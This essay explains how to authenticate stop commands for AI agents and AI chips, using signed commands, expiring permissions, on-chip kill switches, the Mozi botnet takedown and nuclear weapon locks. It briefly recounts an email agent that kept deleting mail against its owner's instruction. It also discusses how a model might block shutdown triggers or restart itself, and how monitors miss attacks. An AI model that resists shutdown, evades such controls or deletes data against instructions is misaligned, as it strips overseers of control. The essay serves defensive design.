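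Yue's request was clearly legitimate, because the agent was hers, it was working in her inbox, and she was asking it to do less. A model should have stopped at once under either OpenAI's rule that the later of two equal instructions takes precedence or Anthropic's lower bar for accepting requests to be more careful. Judging correctly who may stop an agent doesn't help if the request never reaches the model, or if the model doesn't act on it.

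The approval rule would have been more reliable if software outside the model had enforced it. In its 2025 rules, OpenAI proposed recording each task's limits, such as permitted tools and maximum cost, in a structured format that the platform running the agent could enforce. If Yue's mail program had required her to press a button before every deletion, the agent could not have deleted any email without her approval, even after losing track of her instruction.

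Yue's run to the Mac mini worked on the same principle. Someone at the computer can end the program whether or not the model understands the request or believes that it comes from the owner. This does depend on the model not undoing the shutdown, and an agent with full control of its owner's computer might be able to arrange for itself to start again. The developers' rules against evading shutdown matter most here, because the model can stay stopped without knowing who sent a message, and software outside the model can check the sender.

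## Authenticating a stop command

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to set its prices, and at 14:00 the engineer on duty sees the agent marking every item down to a penny. She sends a stop command from her laptop to the verifier, a small program on another machine that can cut the agent off. The command has six fields.

| Field | Value | What the verifier compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Duty engineer | A list of key holders and what each may stop |
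| Target | Pricing agent, live site | The name of the agent it controls |
| Action | Stop | The actions this sender may order |
| Counter | 42 | The last number it accepted, which was 41 |
| Expiry | 14:05 | Its own clock |
| Signature | A long number calculated from the other fields and the engineer's private key | The other fields, using her public key |

The verifier checks the signature first, because until then anyone could have written the other fields. It then confirms that the command names the right agent, that the engineer may stop it, that 42 is higher than the last number accepted, 41, and that the time is before 14:05. If every check passes, it saves 42 as the last number accepted and then stops the agent. If it stopped the agent first and crashed before saving the number, a copy of the command would work again after a restart.

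A vandal can't write a valid stop command from scratch because producing a matching signature requires the private key. Editing a genuine command also fails because the signature depends on every field, so changing "test site" to "live site" or 14:05 to 18:05 makes it invalid. If the vandal records the engineer's command and sends an exact copy a minute later, the signature is valid, but the verifier rejects the copy because it has already accepted number 42. Anyone who overhears a secret code, like the four-digit ones that once locked some nuclear weapons, can use it, whereas a signature on command 42 doesn't help anyone sign command 43.

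The expiry time prevents a less obvious attack, in which the vandal intercepts the engineer's command before it arrives and sends it later. Suppose the engineer has since fixed the prices some other way and left the agent running. If the vandal sends the stolen command at midnight, it passes the counter check because the verifier has never seen number 42. The verifier rejects it only because it has expired.

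A counter works over a one-way connection, whereas the nonce described earlier requires the verifier to send a number first. But the sender and the verifier must both keep count. If the shop restores the verifier from an old backup, old commands pass the counter check again. If the engineer's laptop loses its count and starts from 1, the verifier rejects every stop she sends until she gets past 42. Expiry times depend on the verifier's clock, and anyone who can set it forward can make every genuine stop look expired.

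These fields resemble those in a format that many websites already use for signed statements, such as confirmation that a user has logged in. *JSON Web Token (JWT)* (Jones, 2015) defines fields for the issuer, the intended recipient, the expiry time and a unique identifier that can prevent replay. A recipient must reject a message that fails any validation step, but may allow a few minutes' leeway for differences between clocks.

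The format would suit a stop command if the designer changed its defaults. All of those fields are optional. Recipients must also ignore fields they don't understand, unless the application requires otherwise. If the engineer added a field limiting the stop to the German site, an older verifier might therefore stop the agent everywhere. The standard also requires software to support unsigned messages, and leaves each application to decide what it will accept. For a stop command, the designer should decide this in advance, and the verifier should never rely on the message to determine how to check it.

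Limits on what each sender may stop matter as much as the signature. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Salesforce's Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a company's entire account. It then blocks the credentials the agent needs to continue. A duty engineer probably needs to stop one agent at short notice. If her key can also halt the whole account, a thief who steals her laptop can halt it too.

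### What the verifier has to store

Instead of the engineer's public key, the verifier could store a secret key that it shares with her laptop. The command would then carry a tag instead of a signature, and the other checks would stay the same. However, a thief who opened the verifier could take the key and forge commands.

The danger of a shared key grows with the number of processors that hold it. Suppose 10,000 processors share one key, and each year there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that someone extracts it from any given processor. The chance of at least one extraction is 1 − 0.99999^10,000, or about 9.5% a year, and a single extraction exposes all 10,000 processors. The company could give each processor its own key, so that a leak affects only one, but it would then have to guard 10,000 keys and write 10,000 separate messages to stop every processor.

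Public keys still need protection from tampering. If an attacker replaces the engineer's public key with their own, the verifier will accept the attacker's stop commands and reject the engineer's.

Public-key signatures provide better evidence of who ordered a stop than shared-key tags do. When two parties share a key, either could have made a given tag, so the records can't show whether the stop came from the authorized person or from someone with access to the verifier. A signature rules out anyone who had access only to the verifier, which helps when a company investigates abuse. However, shared-key checks are usually faster and need simpler circuits, which matters when the verifier is part of a chip.

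Designers can also make the verifier hard to open. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part II*, discuss enclosures for AI processors that show signs of tampering or permanently disable the processor when opened. Disabling the processor protects the key, but it also gives anyone who can reach the hardware an unauthenticated way to stop it permanently. That is probably acceptable in a guarded building, where an intruder who reached the processor could destroy it anyway. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system that does not rely solely on seals or keys stored in hardware.

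### Keeping the check out of the model's reach

A language model can't authenticate a stop command just by reading it. A developer could give the model a tool that checks signatures, but the result would arrive as text in the model's context, where a web page could imitate it by including the words "signature valid". Putting a shared key in the system prompt would be worse, since a stranger might get the model to reveal it. The software that verifies the signature should receive the command directly and stop the agent without going through the model.

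The verifier also has to run somewhere the model can't modify it. An agent with administrator rights on that machine could delete the program, replace the key or alter the clock. An agent asked to free up disk space could also delete the verifier by accident because it didn't recognise the program.

One remedy is to run the check with more privileges than the software it controls. *FAARM* (2025) proposes this for the firmware, or built-in software, of Arm's Mali graphics processors. A highly privileged program called the secure monitor checks the firmware's signature before the graphics processor does any protected work. The proposal also addresses attackers who overwrite the firmware after the check but before it runs, or who reinstall an old version with a genuine signature and known flaws. Similarly, the verifier of a stop command must act on the exact copy it checked, and must not treat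 an old command as current just because its signature is genuine.

Running the verifier as a separate program on the same computer may not be enough. University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* reports a graphics card flaw that can lead to a takeover of the whole system.

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) propose putting the enforcement in the chip's circuits. They assume that a model may run code, modify its own low-level programs and interact with the operating system, but that neither the model nor a person holding the chip can alter those circuits. If so, no software setting can turn the mechanism off. They also want the path that carries the trigger to be as well protected as the mechanism. Otherwise, a chip could check a signature correctly and then pass the result through software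 that the model can edit.

Even a well-placed verifier can't act on a stop command it never receives. Ma and Forzani expect that models and hostile people may try to intercept or block an external shutdown trigger, and cryptography doesn't prevent blocking. This is one reason some designers prefer permissions that expire.

### A stop built into the chip

*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton University senior thesis, describes a design for an authenticated stop for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models. A monitor outside the chip decides when to act and sends a 64-byte message. A module on the chip authenticates the message and then disables or slows the processor. The module has no software interface that a model could use to bypass it.

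The message uses ChaCha20-Poly1305, a common shared-key method that encrypts data and attaches an authentication tag. The module stores the secret key and a replay counter. It detects messages by monitoring data on its way to the GPU's memory, at a point hidden from the operating system and the running model.

Forzani wrote the design as a register-transfer-level description, which specifies a circuit in enough detail to simulate it before anyone makes a chip, and built it into two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. In both, the module authenticated messages correctly, rejected replays and switched state as intended. Each check took about 1,376 clock cycles, or 1.4 millionths of a second at a billion cycles a second. The cryptographic module would occupy less than a millionth of a GPU's area, so neither delay nor chip area is a good argument against checking stop commands on the chip.

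The thesis also describes an attempt to hide the message in ordinary language. Software writes sentences whose embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent meaning, encode the message. Recovering it requires a full run of a language model. The stop command is then sent as text, as Anthropic's test string was, but a stranger could not trigger a stop by copying the sentences because the counter would reject the repeated message.

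The scheme hid stop commands less successfully than it authenticated them. An observer can pick out the sentences using a standard measure of how predictable text is, and the program that decodes them produces a pattern of activity unlike a model's normal work. Forzani names these as the two main things to improve. Neither weakness lets anyone forge a stop, but somebody who can recognise one in transit has a better chance of blocking it.

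Simulations can't show how hard it would be to extract the secret key from a finished chip, which matters a great deal for a shared-key design, especially if many chips hold the same key. TinyGPU and VortexGPU are also far simpler than commercial AI processors, and a test on one processor is weak evidence of what would happen in a job spread over thousands.

The module works as a toggle, so a second valid message reverses the first. An operator who wasn't sure a stop had arrived might send another and turn the processor back on. Separate commands for stopping and restarting would avoid this, as would a reliable report of the processor's current state.

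Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a design that puts thousands of independent security blocks in each processor. The blocks use public-key cryptography to check signatures on licences to run, and random nonces prevent anyone from reusing an old licence.

The designer also has to decide what a valid command does. Ma and Forzani slow the processor by restricting its memory system. Malek (2026) designed a circuit for one such restriction in a companion Princeton thesis, *The AI Kill Switch*. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, a common AI processor, Ma and Forzani reduced speed by up to 80%. Adding delays to the L2 cache, which stores recently used data, greatly slowed the model when it was writing an answer but hardly affected it when it was reading a prompt. Shrinking the cache greatly slowed reading and hardly affected writing.

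Most of the six other kinds of program tested slowed far less than the language model. On a processor that also does other work, a false alarm that triggers the slowdown would therefore do less damage than one that triggers a complete shutdown. But a model slowed by 80% still runs at a fifth of its normal speed. If it is deleting a database, the slowdown gives people more time to step in, but the deletion continues unless they do.

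### Who stopped Mozi?

Somebody has already used a signed command to disable machines on a large scale, though the machines were not running AI. They were part of Mozi, a botnet, which is a network of infected devices that criminals control remotely. According to The Record, Mozi infected more than 1.5 million devices after its discovery in 2019, including home routers and digital cameras.

Devices in the Mozi botnet passed commands to one another without a central server. As 360 Netlab's *Mozi, Another Botnet Using DHT* explains, anyone could easily pose as one of these devices, so each device checked commands for itself. A command was a 528-byte file containing 428 bytes of instructions, a 96-byte signature and 4 bytes that controlled updates. Every copy of the malware contained two public keys, and a device carried out a command only if the command's signature was valid.

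360 Netlab reverse-engineered the malware and published both keys, but nobody could use them to sign commands. If Mozi had used a shared key, anyone who reverse-engineered one copy could have taken over or disabled the whole network. This protection took up space, since the signature alone was longer than Forzani's entire message.

ESET's *Who killed Mozi?* reports that the Mozi botnet's activity collapsed in India on 8 August 2023 and in China on 16 August. On 27 September, ESET found the kill switch. Someone had signed a control file with the correct private keys and sent it eight times, each time with an instruction for the device to download and install an update. The update ended the Mozi process, replaced Mozi's file with itself, disabled some services and blocked several network ports.

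The kill switch is still the best explanation for the collapse, but the dates don't quite fit. ESET lists the server that hosted the update as first seen on 20 September, more than a month after the collapse in India, so ESET may have caught a later round of commands rather than the ones that caused the August falls. ESET also found two versions of the control file, the newer one a modified wrapper around the older, which is consistent with an earlier round.

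ESET suggests that either Mozi's creators or Chinese law enforcement sent the 2023 command, and that the police may have forced the creators to cooperate. In ESET's *Infamous IoT botnet Mozi taken down via a kill switch*, the researcher Ivan Bešina allows that the police may instead have enlisted them. The Record notes that China had arrested the creators in 2021, so it is harder to believe that they acted freely two years later. But an accomplice could have kept the keys, or someone could have stolen them. 360 Netlab's *The Mostly Dead Mozi and Its’ Lingering Bots* attributed another piece of malware to the same author because its keys matched, but only after "excluding the possibility of private key leakage." Anyone who names the sender of the 2023 command has to make a similar assumption about who held the keys.

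The stop command did not eliminate Mozi either. In *MoZombie*, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen counted an average of 12,501 infected devices a day in 2025, compared with about 17,000 in a 2022 study. The comparison is rough because the studies used different measurements. Half of the infections tracked in *MoZombie* lasted less than about ten and a half hours, but the network persists because infected devices keep passing the malware to vulnerable ones, including devices that may have been infected only after the stop command went out. The devices still follow old instructions, and Mohammed and colleagues warn that Mozi's operators could revive the botnet.

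### What a valid signature leaves unproved

If the pricing agent's verifier accepts the stop command, the shop knows that somebody used the engineer's private key to sign that exact message. She may have left the company last week and still be on the list. A thief may have copied her key. Malware on her laptop could show her the name of the test agent while she signs a stop command for the live one.

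Mozi shows that a valid signature doesn't make the sender of a command a legitimate principal. The owners of the infected routers and cameras had never agreed to join a botnet. They were entitled to stop the malware on their own devices, but they had no key that it would accept. Whoever sent the 2023 command had the key and used it to install new software on those devices without asking the owners, though many of them would probably have been grateful.

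A signature also doesn't show whether the signer had a choice. If the police forced Mozi's creators to cooperate, the devices checked the command the same way they would have otherwise. A company can make coercion harder by requiring several key holders in different places to agree.

Finally, an authorized person can freely sign a stop command by mistake. At OpenAI, Axios reports, an AI monitor alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and they must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. This rule seems sensible when waiting could be dangerous, but authorized staff will sometimes pause an agent that was doing nothing wrong. Staff can also fail to send a stop command when one is needed. In Anthropic's tests of its own monitoring, according to Axios, half of 40 simulated attacks escaped detection in all ten trials, so staff who relied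 on that monitor would not have known there was anything to stop.

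## Choosing between a stop command and permission that expires

If a fault cuts the shop's verifier off from the network at 13:59, the stop command that the engineer signs at 14:00 never arrives, and the agent keeps selling everything for a penny. With expiring permission, the agent can run only while the verifier holds a recent signed permission, so if the link breaks, the agent halts once the last permission expires. Many petrol lawnmowers work in a similar way, stopping the engine when the user releases a bar on the handle. Some people have also proposed tanks that need a renewal code to keep working.

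The same default hurts a shop whose agent is behaving well. If the link breaks on the busiest day of the year, the agent stops, and the shop has to set its prices by hand until someone repairs the link.

| | Stop command | Expiring permission |
|---|---|---|
| Message never arrives | The system keeps running | The system halts when its permission lapses |
| Spoofing | A forged stop halts a system that should run | A forged permission keeps a system running that should halt |
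| Lockout | If the key is lost, rightful principals can't stop the system | If the key is lost, rightful users lose the system |
| Abuse | A key holder sends an unjustified stop | A key holder refuses a renewal without good reason |

An attacker can block messages without a key. Blocking them keeps an agent running if it waits for a stop command and halts it if it depends on renewals, so the choice should depend largely on which outcome attackers are likely to want. An agent that guards a network is safer with a stop command, because an intruder wants it to halt. A smuggler wants stolen processors to keep running, which is a good reason to make their permission expire.

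Abuse is also harder to prove with expiring permissions, because a manager can halt a customer's agent by withholding a renewal and then blame a network failure. A stop command has to be signed, and the signature is evidence.

Expiry protects against inattention only if a person approves the renewals. If software renews the permission every night unless somebody objects, an agent whose misbehavior goes unnoticed will keep running, as it would if stopping it required a command. Requiring a person's approval fixes this at first, but someone who has approved 200 routine renewals probably won't check the next one carefully.

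### How long should a permission last?

Suppose each permission lasts 24 hours and the verifier collects a new one every 12. When the link breaks, the agent always has at least 12 hours left, so it keeps running through any shorter outage. But if the company decides to stop the agent by refusing the next renewal, it has to wait 12 to 24 hours for the current permission to run out.

If a permission lasts T hours and the verifier renews it every R hours, the agent keeps running through any outage shorter than T − R, and a refusal takes between T − R and T hours to stop it. Making the agent tolerate longer outages therefore also makes it slower to stop. With ten-minute permissions renewed every five minutes, the company can stop the agent within ten minutes, but a ten-minute outage also stops it.

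A twelve-hour delay is far too long when an agent is selling stock for a penny, but it matters much less when someone is using smuggled chips to train a model over several months.

A designer can use both triggers, with a stop command for speed and a one-day permission in case the command never arrives. The pricing agent would then stop within seconds if the network is working and within a day if it isn't. The drawback is that an attacker could halt it wrongly in two ways, by forging a stop command or by blocking the renewals. That risk would be worth accepting for an agent that could do a lot of damage, but not for one that people depend on every minute.

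### A chip that runs on an allowance

The case for permission that expires is clearest when the chips' owner may be hiding them. Petrie rejects an off signal because nobody can reliably send one to chips in an unknown place, behind physical shielding and with no internet connection. If a smuggler keeps a thousand processors in a sealed basement, the signal never reaches them. If the processors need fresh permission to run, the smuggler has to get that permission into the basement, and the same isolation makes this harder.

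Each of the thousands of security blocks in Petrie's design goes through the same steps:

1. The block generates a random nonce and sends it to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
2. The authoriser uses a private key to sign a licence for that nonce and sends it back.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuit. If the licence is valid, the block adds a set amount to its stored allowance.
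4. The block subtracts one from the allowance for each operation it performs. At zero, it stops.

Each block does a simple job the chip needs, such as adding numbers or routing data. One block might send data left if an address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. When the block's allowance runs out, the data no longer gets through, and the chip's calculations go wrong.

The allowance counts operations instead of hours, so a block doesn't need a clock that someone could set back. But the authoriser has to estimate how many operations make up a day's work, and the allowance will last longer if the chip sits idle at night.

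The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so a power cut erases any remaining permission, even several days' worth. If the network is down too, the chip can't resume work until someone delivers new licences.

### Checking the numbers

An old licence works again only if a block happens to generate the same nonce. A 128-bit nonce has 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) possible values. Petrie assumes 36 trillion earlier licences, so the chance that a new nonce matches any of them is (3.6 × 10^13) / (3.4 × 10^38), or about 10^-25. At a billion new nonces a second, the first match would take about 300 million years on average.

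The 36 trillion doesn't follow from the inputs Petrie lists. He multiplies 1,000 blocks per chip by a million chips, two licences a day and five years, which comes to 3.65 trillion. Reaching 36 trillion takes 10,000 blocks per chip, a number he uses elsewhere in the paper. The error is harmless because fewer licences make a match even less likely. A faulty random number generator would matter much more, since it could repeat numbers. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness, and giving some blocks a nonce made from an identity number and a counter instead.

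Petrie's estimate of the space required is also about right. Each block needs roughly 40,000 transistors, mostly to check signatures, so 10,000 blocks need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100, a common AI processor. However, transistor count is only a rough guide to area, and Petrie acknowledges that fitting in thousands of blocks could complicate the chip's layout.

The licences may be a bigger burden than the circuits. With 10,000 blocks on each of a million chips and two licences a day for each block, the authoriser would have to sign 20 billion licences daily, or about 230,000 a second. No person could check them individually, so software would have to sign them. A company can keep a stop key in a safe until the key is needed, but a licensing key would be in constant use, which gives thieves more opportunities to steal it.

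### Stolen keys, lost keys and broken links

A thief with the authoriser's private key could sign unlimited licences, and the off-switch would no longer restrain anyone the thief gave them to. Petrie recommends requiring a quorum to use the key and using hardware security modules, which sign with a key without revealing it. He would also give different batches of chips different keys, so that one stolen key couldn't license them all.

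Recovering from the theft of the private key looks difficult. Petrie builds the public key permanently into the circuit so that nobody can change it by accident or on purpose. The authoriser therefore can't replace it after a theft, and blocks that rely on it will accept the thief's licences for as long as the chips last.

If an attacker instead destroys every copy of the private key, nobody can sign new licences, and the chips stop permanently once their allowances run out. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places and strictly controlling who can enter them. More backups make it harder to destroy every copy, but they also give thieves more places to look for one.

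To cope with broken links, he suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as a fallback. This should get most rightful users through an outage, but an authoriser who wants to stop a chip may have to wait days, because the design cannot take back an allowance once a block has accepted it.

Petrie's blocks are only a design, whereas Forzani at least simulated the authenticated stop described earlier. Petrie also leaves open who should authorise the chips, mentioning domestic regulators and countries in an international agreement as options. That choice may matter more to a chip's owner than anything in the circuit, because the same block could serve a court that acts only after a hearing or a ministry that refuses to renew permission for its critics.

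### Licensing chips or checking their work

Petrie's design is a form of offline licensing, in which a chip works only if it has a licence but doesn't need a permanent connection to receive one. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest that governments and AI developers might want offline licensing if the risks from AI become serious enough, or when they deal with people they don't trust. The researchers also think it could help countries cooperate by making each more confident that the others were following the same rules.

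A simpler version might not need new circuits. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a firmware change could make existing processors require occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. This would be much quicker to introduce, but it would depend on the security the processors already have.

A plain licence permits any kind of work, so an authoriser who renews one for a data centre doesn't learn whether the owner is folding proteins or training a model that breaks an agreement. Petrie and Aarne's flexible hardware-enabled guarantees address this by adding a guarantee processor, which checks what the AI processor does against agreed rules. For example, it could count the calculations in a training run and enforce a limit, without showing the developer's model to an inspector.

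A broken link should do less harm under this system, because the guarantee processor can check the rules on the spot. The two approaches can also be combined. Petrie and Aarne describe granting new licences only if auditors receive evidence that the owner has kept to the rules.

Guarantees also give a single authoriser less room for abuse. The system would accept a change to the rules only if enough stakeholders, named in advance, approved it. Nobody could then halt a chip just by not renewing its licence. But in an emergency that the existing rules didn't cover, the stakeholders would have to agree on a new rule before anything stopped. Updates could also change how the system approves later updates, so a large enough group might be able to exclude the rest.

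Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027. They estimated that building it into all the leading processors would take one to four years, and that the new processors would need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in advanced AI development. If manufacturers had started in April 2025, when the report came out, the new processors would have displaced the old ones between late 2028 and early 2033. Petrie's security blocks would probably face a similar delay, so neither is much help to anyone who needs to stop a chip that is already in use.

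### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Any of these schemes would need help from chip designers, and Nvidia, the largest of them, is opposed. Its chief security officer, David Reber, set out the company's position in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* in August 2025, shortly after a Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). Nvidia had an obvious commercial reason to reassure customers in China, but its arguments still deserve an answer.

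Reber mainly argues that a kill switch creates a single point of failure, which he calls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors." Nvidia's processors are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, so anyone who seized control of the switch could do enormous damage. He cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and its existence made people trust the technology less.

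He also objects to taking control away from owners. He accepts a phone's remote-wipe feature because it is optional and the user controls it. A kill switch in a chip, he argues, is more like a car dealer keeping a remote control for your parking brake in case the dealer decides you shouldn't be driving.

Nobody seems to have published a direct rebuttal, but supporters of these designs have addressed some of the same concerns. Petrie and Aarne want their designs to be open source so that outsiders can check them for backdoors. This answers the objection that the control is hidden, but users who don't want the control still couldn't override it.

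The rules needn't cover medical scanners or games consoles either. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that advanced data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, and argue that rules could be limited to them. This limit would exclude most of the equipment on Reber's list, though a hospital that rents computing from a data centre could still lose its service.

Reber's point about hackers applies less strongly to expiring permissions than to stop commands. Petrie's blocks accept no stop message, so a hacker who steals the key can use it to keep chips running but not to switch off anyone else's. But there is still a single point of failure, because an attacker who destroys the keys or keeps the licensing service down for long enough can halt every chip that depends on it.

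The parking-brake objection is the hardest to answer because it concerns abuse by people who hold valid keys. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chip companies could benefit from mechanisms that enforce their terms of service, for instance against customers who train AI on cheaper gaming processors. Reber's car dealer does something quite similar. Requiring several stakeholders to agree would help only if some of them have reason to side with the owner.

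### What Congress is considering

The Chip Security Act, the main US bill on chip security, is about finding chips, not disabling them. House members introduced it in May 2025 to combat smuggling to China. The original text, in ETO AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. A licensing lock might fit that definition, but the bill's requirements are narrower.

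*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require exported chips to have a way to check for illegal diversion. Periodic inspections could meet this requirement. The quoted clauses don't mention switching a chip off, and they call for techniques that are already feasible when the law takes effect, which seems to rule out circuits like Petrie's for now because nobody has built them.

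The committee approved the bill 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia hasn't confirmed this, and Foster says the representatives put nothing in writing.

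The bill is close to passing as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has approved every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December 2026 to include it and two other export-control bills. One would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class processors to China for at least 18 months, and the other would restrict chipmaking equipment. As of 4 December, Congress had not released the final text.

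Tracking could still make disabling more practical later. An authoriser that knows where a chip is can better justify refusing its next licence, and O'Gara and colleagues mention deactivating chips that turn up in countries under export controls. Without a licensing lock, a government that finds a smuggled chip must rely on customs officers, courts and diplomacy to recover it.

Nvidia has partly moved away from the principle that owners should control such software. Faisal reports that on 30 November Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its processors would have to install Fleet Intelligence, monitoring software that had been optional for them. It can track processors for US government audits, but it doesn't disable them.

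## Lessons from weapon controls on codes, lockout and recall

Nvidia's objection that a kill switch would help hackers has a Cold War precedent. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the US Air Force's nuclear bombers and long-range missiles, refused to install a way to destroy its missiles after launch because the Soviet Union might learn to use it. SAC also disliked coded locks that would keep its crews from launching without permission, because the locks could also block an authorized launch. Designers of AI shutdown triggers face versions of both problems.

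### Always and never

A nuclear weapon should always detonate when the right person orders it and never at any other time. A Newsday article on Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control* calls this the "always/never" dilemma and describes the two goals as nearly impossible to reconcile.

Preventing wrongful use conflicts with ensuring rightful use because every safeguard against the first can also block the second. Suppose 2% of missiles would fail for mechanical reasons, and a new lock adds a 1% chance that a crew never receives its code. If the two risks are independent, the share of missiles that work falls from 98% to 0.98 × 0.99, or about 97%. A commander could probably accept about ten more failures per thousand missiles.

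Elliott (2005) points out in *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* that if one level of command holds all the codes, destroying its headquarters could make the entire stockpile useless. Moving the codes closer to the weapons reduces that danger but gives more people a chance to leak or misuse the codes.

### A lock for weapons in allied hands

In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for the nuclear weapons that the United States had assigned to NATO commands, including those with allied forces. His order, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), calls the locks permissive links, and they later became known as permissive action links, or PALs. A PAL prevents anyone without the right code from arming the weapon.

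Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had sent him a list of four things such a lock might do: stop a single deranged person, satisfy the legal and political need for American control, prevent American or allied troops from using a weapon without orders in a crisis, or make a weapon useless to anyone who seized it. Wiesner thought the locks then available would probably stop a deranged individual and would deter troops from acting without orders. Protecting a seized weapon needed more work, because a captor with enough time might bypass the lock. Wiesner wanted research on weapons that would destroy themselves if anyone tried to bypass the lock.

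He also costed five programmes. The smallest covered Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on some allied aircraft, for $2.9 million. Kennedy chose the largest, which covered American and allied weapons throughout the European theatre and cost $23.4 million. Wiesner estimated that installation would finish in August 1964.

The United States was slow to install and upgrade permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks on its nuclear weapons. According to Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no PALs in 1974, and half of all PALs were still mechanical combination locks in 1981. Bellovin reports that the military strongly opposed PALs at first. Officers resented the suggestion that the country couldn't trust them, and they feared that the locks would make weapons less reliable.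 The generals eventually accepted PALs because they could station locked weapons near the front line, where Soviet troops might capture them but couldn't use them.

Wiesner answered the worry about reliability by pointing out that any level of command could hold the codes. If necessary, a headquarters could give the code to the American officer guarding the weapon, which would then be as ready for use as it had been without the lock. This made PALs easier to accept, but it also meant that the same hardware could give strong protection or none, depending on who had the code.

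### Short codes and few guesses

Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997) lists the public categories of PAL. The last column below adds the chance that someone making ten different guesses would find a valid code.

| Category | Code | After too many wrong guesses | Chance of success in ten guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Four digits | No limit listed | 1 in 1,000 |
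| B | Four digits | Later versions lock until someone resets them | 1 in 1,000 |
| C | Six digits | Locks | 1 in 100,000 |
| D | Several six-digit codes | Locks | 1 in 100,000 for each valid code |
| F | Several twelve-digit codes | Locks | 1 in 100 billion for each valid code |

A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, so ten guesses have a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. Without a limit on guesses, someone who tried a code every ten seconds would get through all 10,000 in about 28 hours. The limit therefore matters far more than adding two digits to the code, at least against a thief who has the weapon for a weekend.

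Having several valid codes makes guessing easier. If a six-digit lock accepts five codes, ten guesses have a 1 in 20,000 chance of success, compared with 1 in 100,000 if it accepts only one. But Bellovin explains that multiple codes let commanders unlock one group of weapons without unlocking the rest, and use separate codes for tests or for changing the lock. The target and action fields in a signed stop command make the same distinctions without making the command easier to forge.

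Lockout also makes sabotage easier. Bellovin writes that a weapon will permanently disable itself after too many wrong codes, so a saboteur who can reach the keypad can ruin the weapon without knowing any code. That risk is acceptable for a bomb near the front line, because the army would rather lose the bomb than let an enemy use it.

Lockout would be a poor fit for an AI stop command. If a verifier stopped accepting commands after ten invalid ones, a vandal could send ten and leave the engineer unable to stop her own agent. Signatures make such a limit unnecessary, since nobody could guess a valid one in any realistic number of tries. The verifier can reject invalid commands indefinitely, though it may have to slow down a sender who floods it.

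A PAL permits a weapon's use, and a separate control called command disablement prevents it. *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a US Department of Defense manual, describes command disablement as a feature that someone activates to disable critical parts of the warhead. The chapter also describes active protection, in which the warhead detects tampering and disables those parts without an order.

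If a headquarters loses a PAL code, the weapon is useless until somebody finds the code, whereas a weapon whose command disablement is wrongly triggered needs repair or replacement. The line between the two devices isn't always sharp, since according to Elliott the PAL on the B83-1 bomb can also destroy vital components. An AI system's owner should likewise know whether a mistaken shutdown means restarting a program or buying new processors.

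### Did SAC set the Minuteman code to zeros?

The best-known story about nuclear codes concerns Minuteman, a long-range missile that the Air Force began deploying in underground silos in 1962. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004), who had been a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, wrote that Strategic Air Command (SAC) installed the locks Washington wanted but set them all to 00000000. As part of the launch checklist, crews had to make sure that nobody had dialled in any other digit. When Blair told Robert McNamara, the former defence secretary who had insisted on the locks, McNamara said he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged." Blair thought SAC worried less about an unauthorised launch than about a lock interfering with an authorised one.

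Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the military told Congress "a code consisting of eight zeros has never been used" to enable a Minuteman missile.

Blair (2015) replied with the military's own documents. A 1973 technical manual gives 00000000 as the normal setting of the code switches in the launch centre. The launch checklist had no step for changing the digits, so a crew member turned a switch that passed on whatever the panel showed. In 1978, a revised checklist included a step for inserting an unlock code for the first time. According to SAC's official history for 1977, this was because SAC had decided to remove the enabling code from the launch centres and install new panels that would work only with a code that arrived in the launch order.

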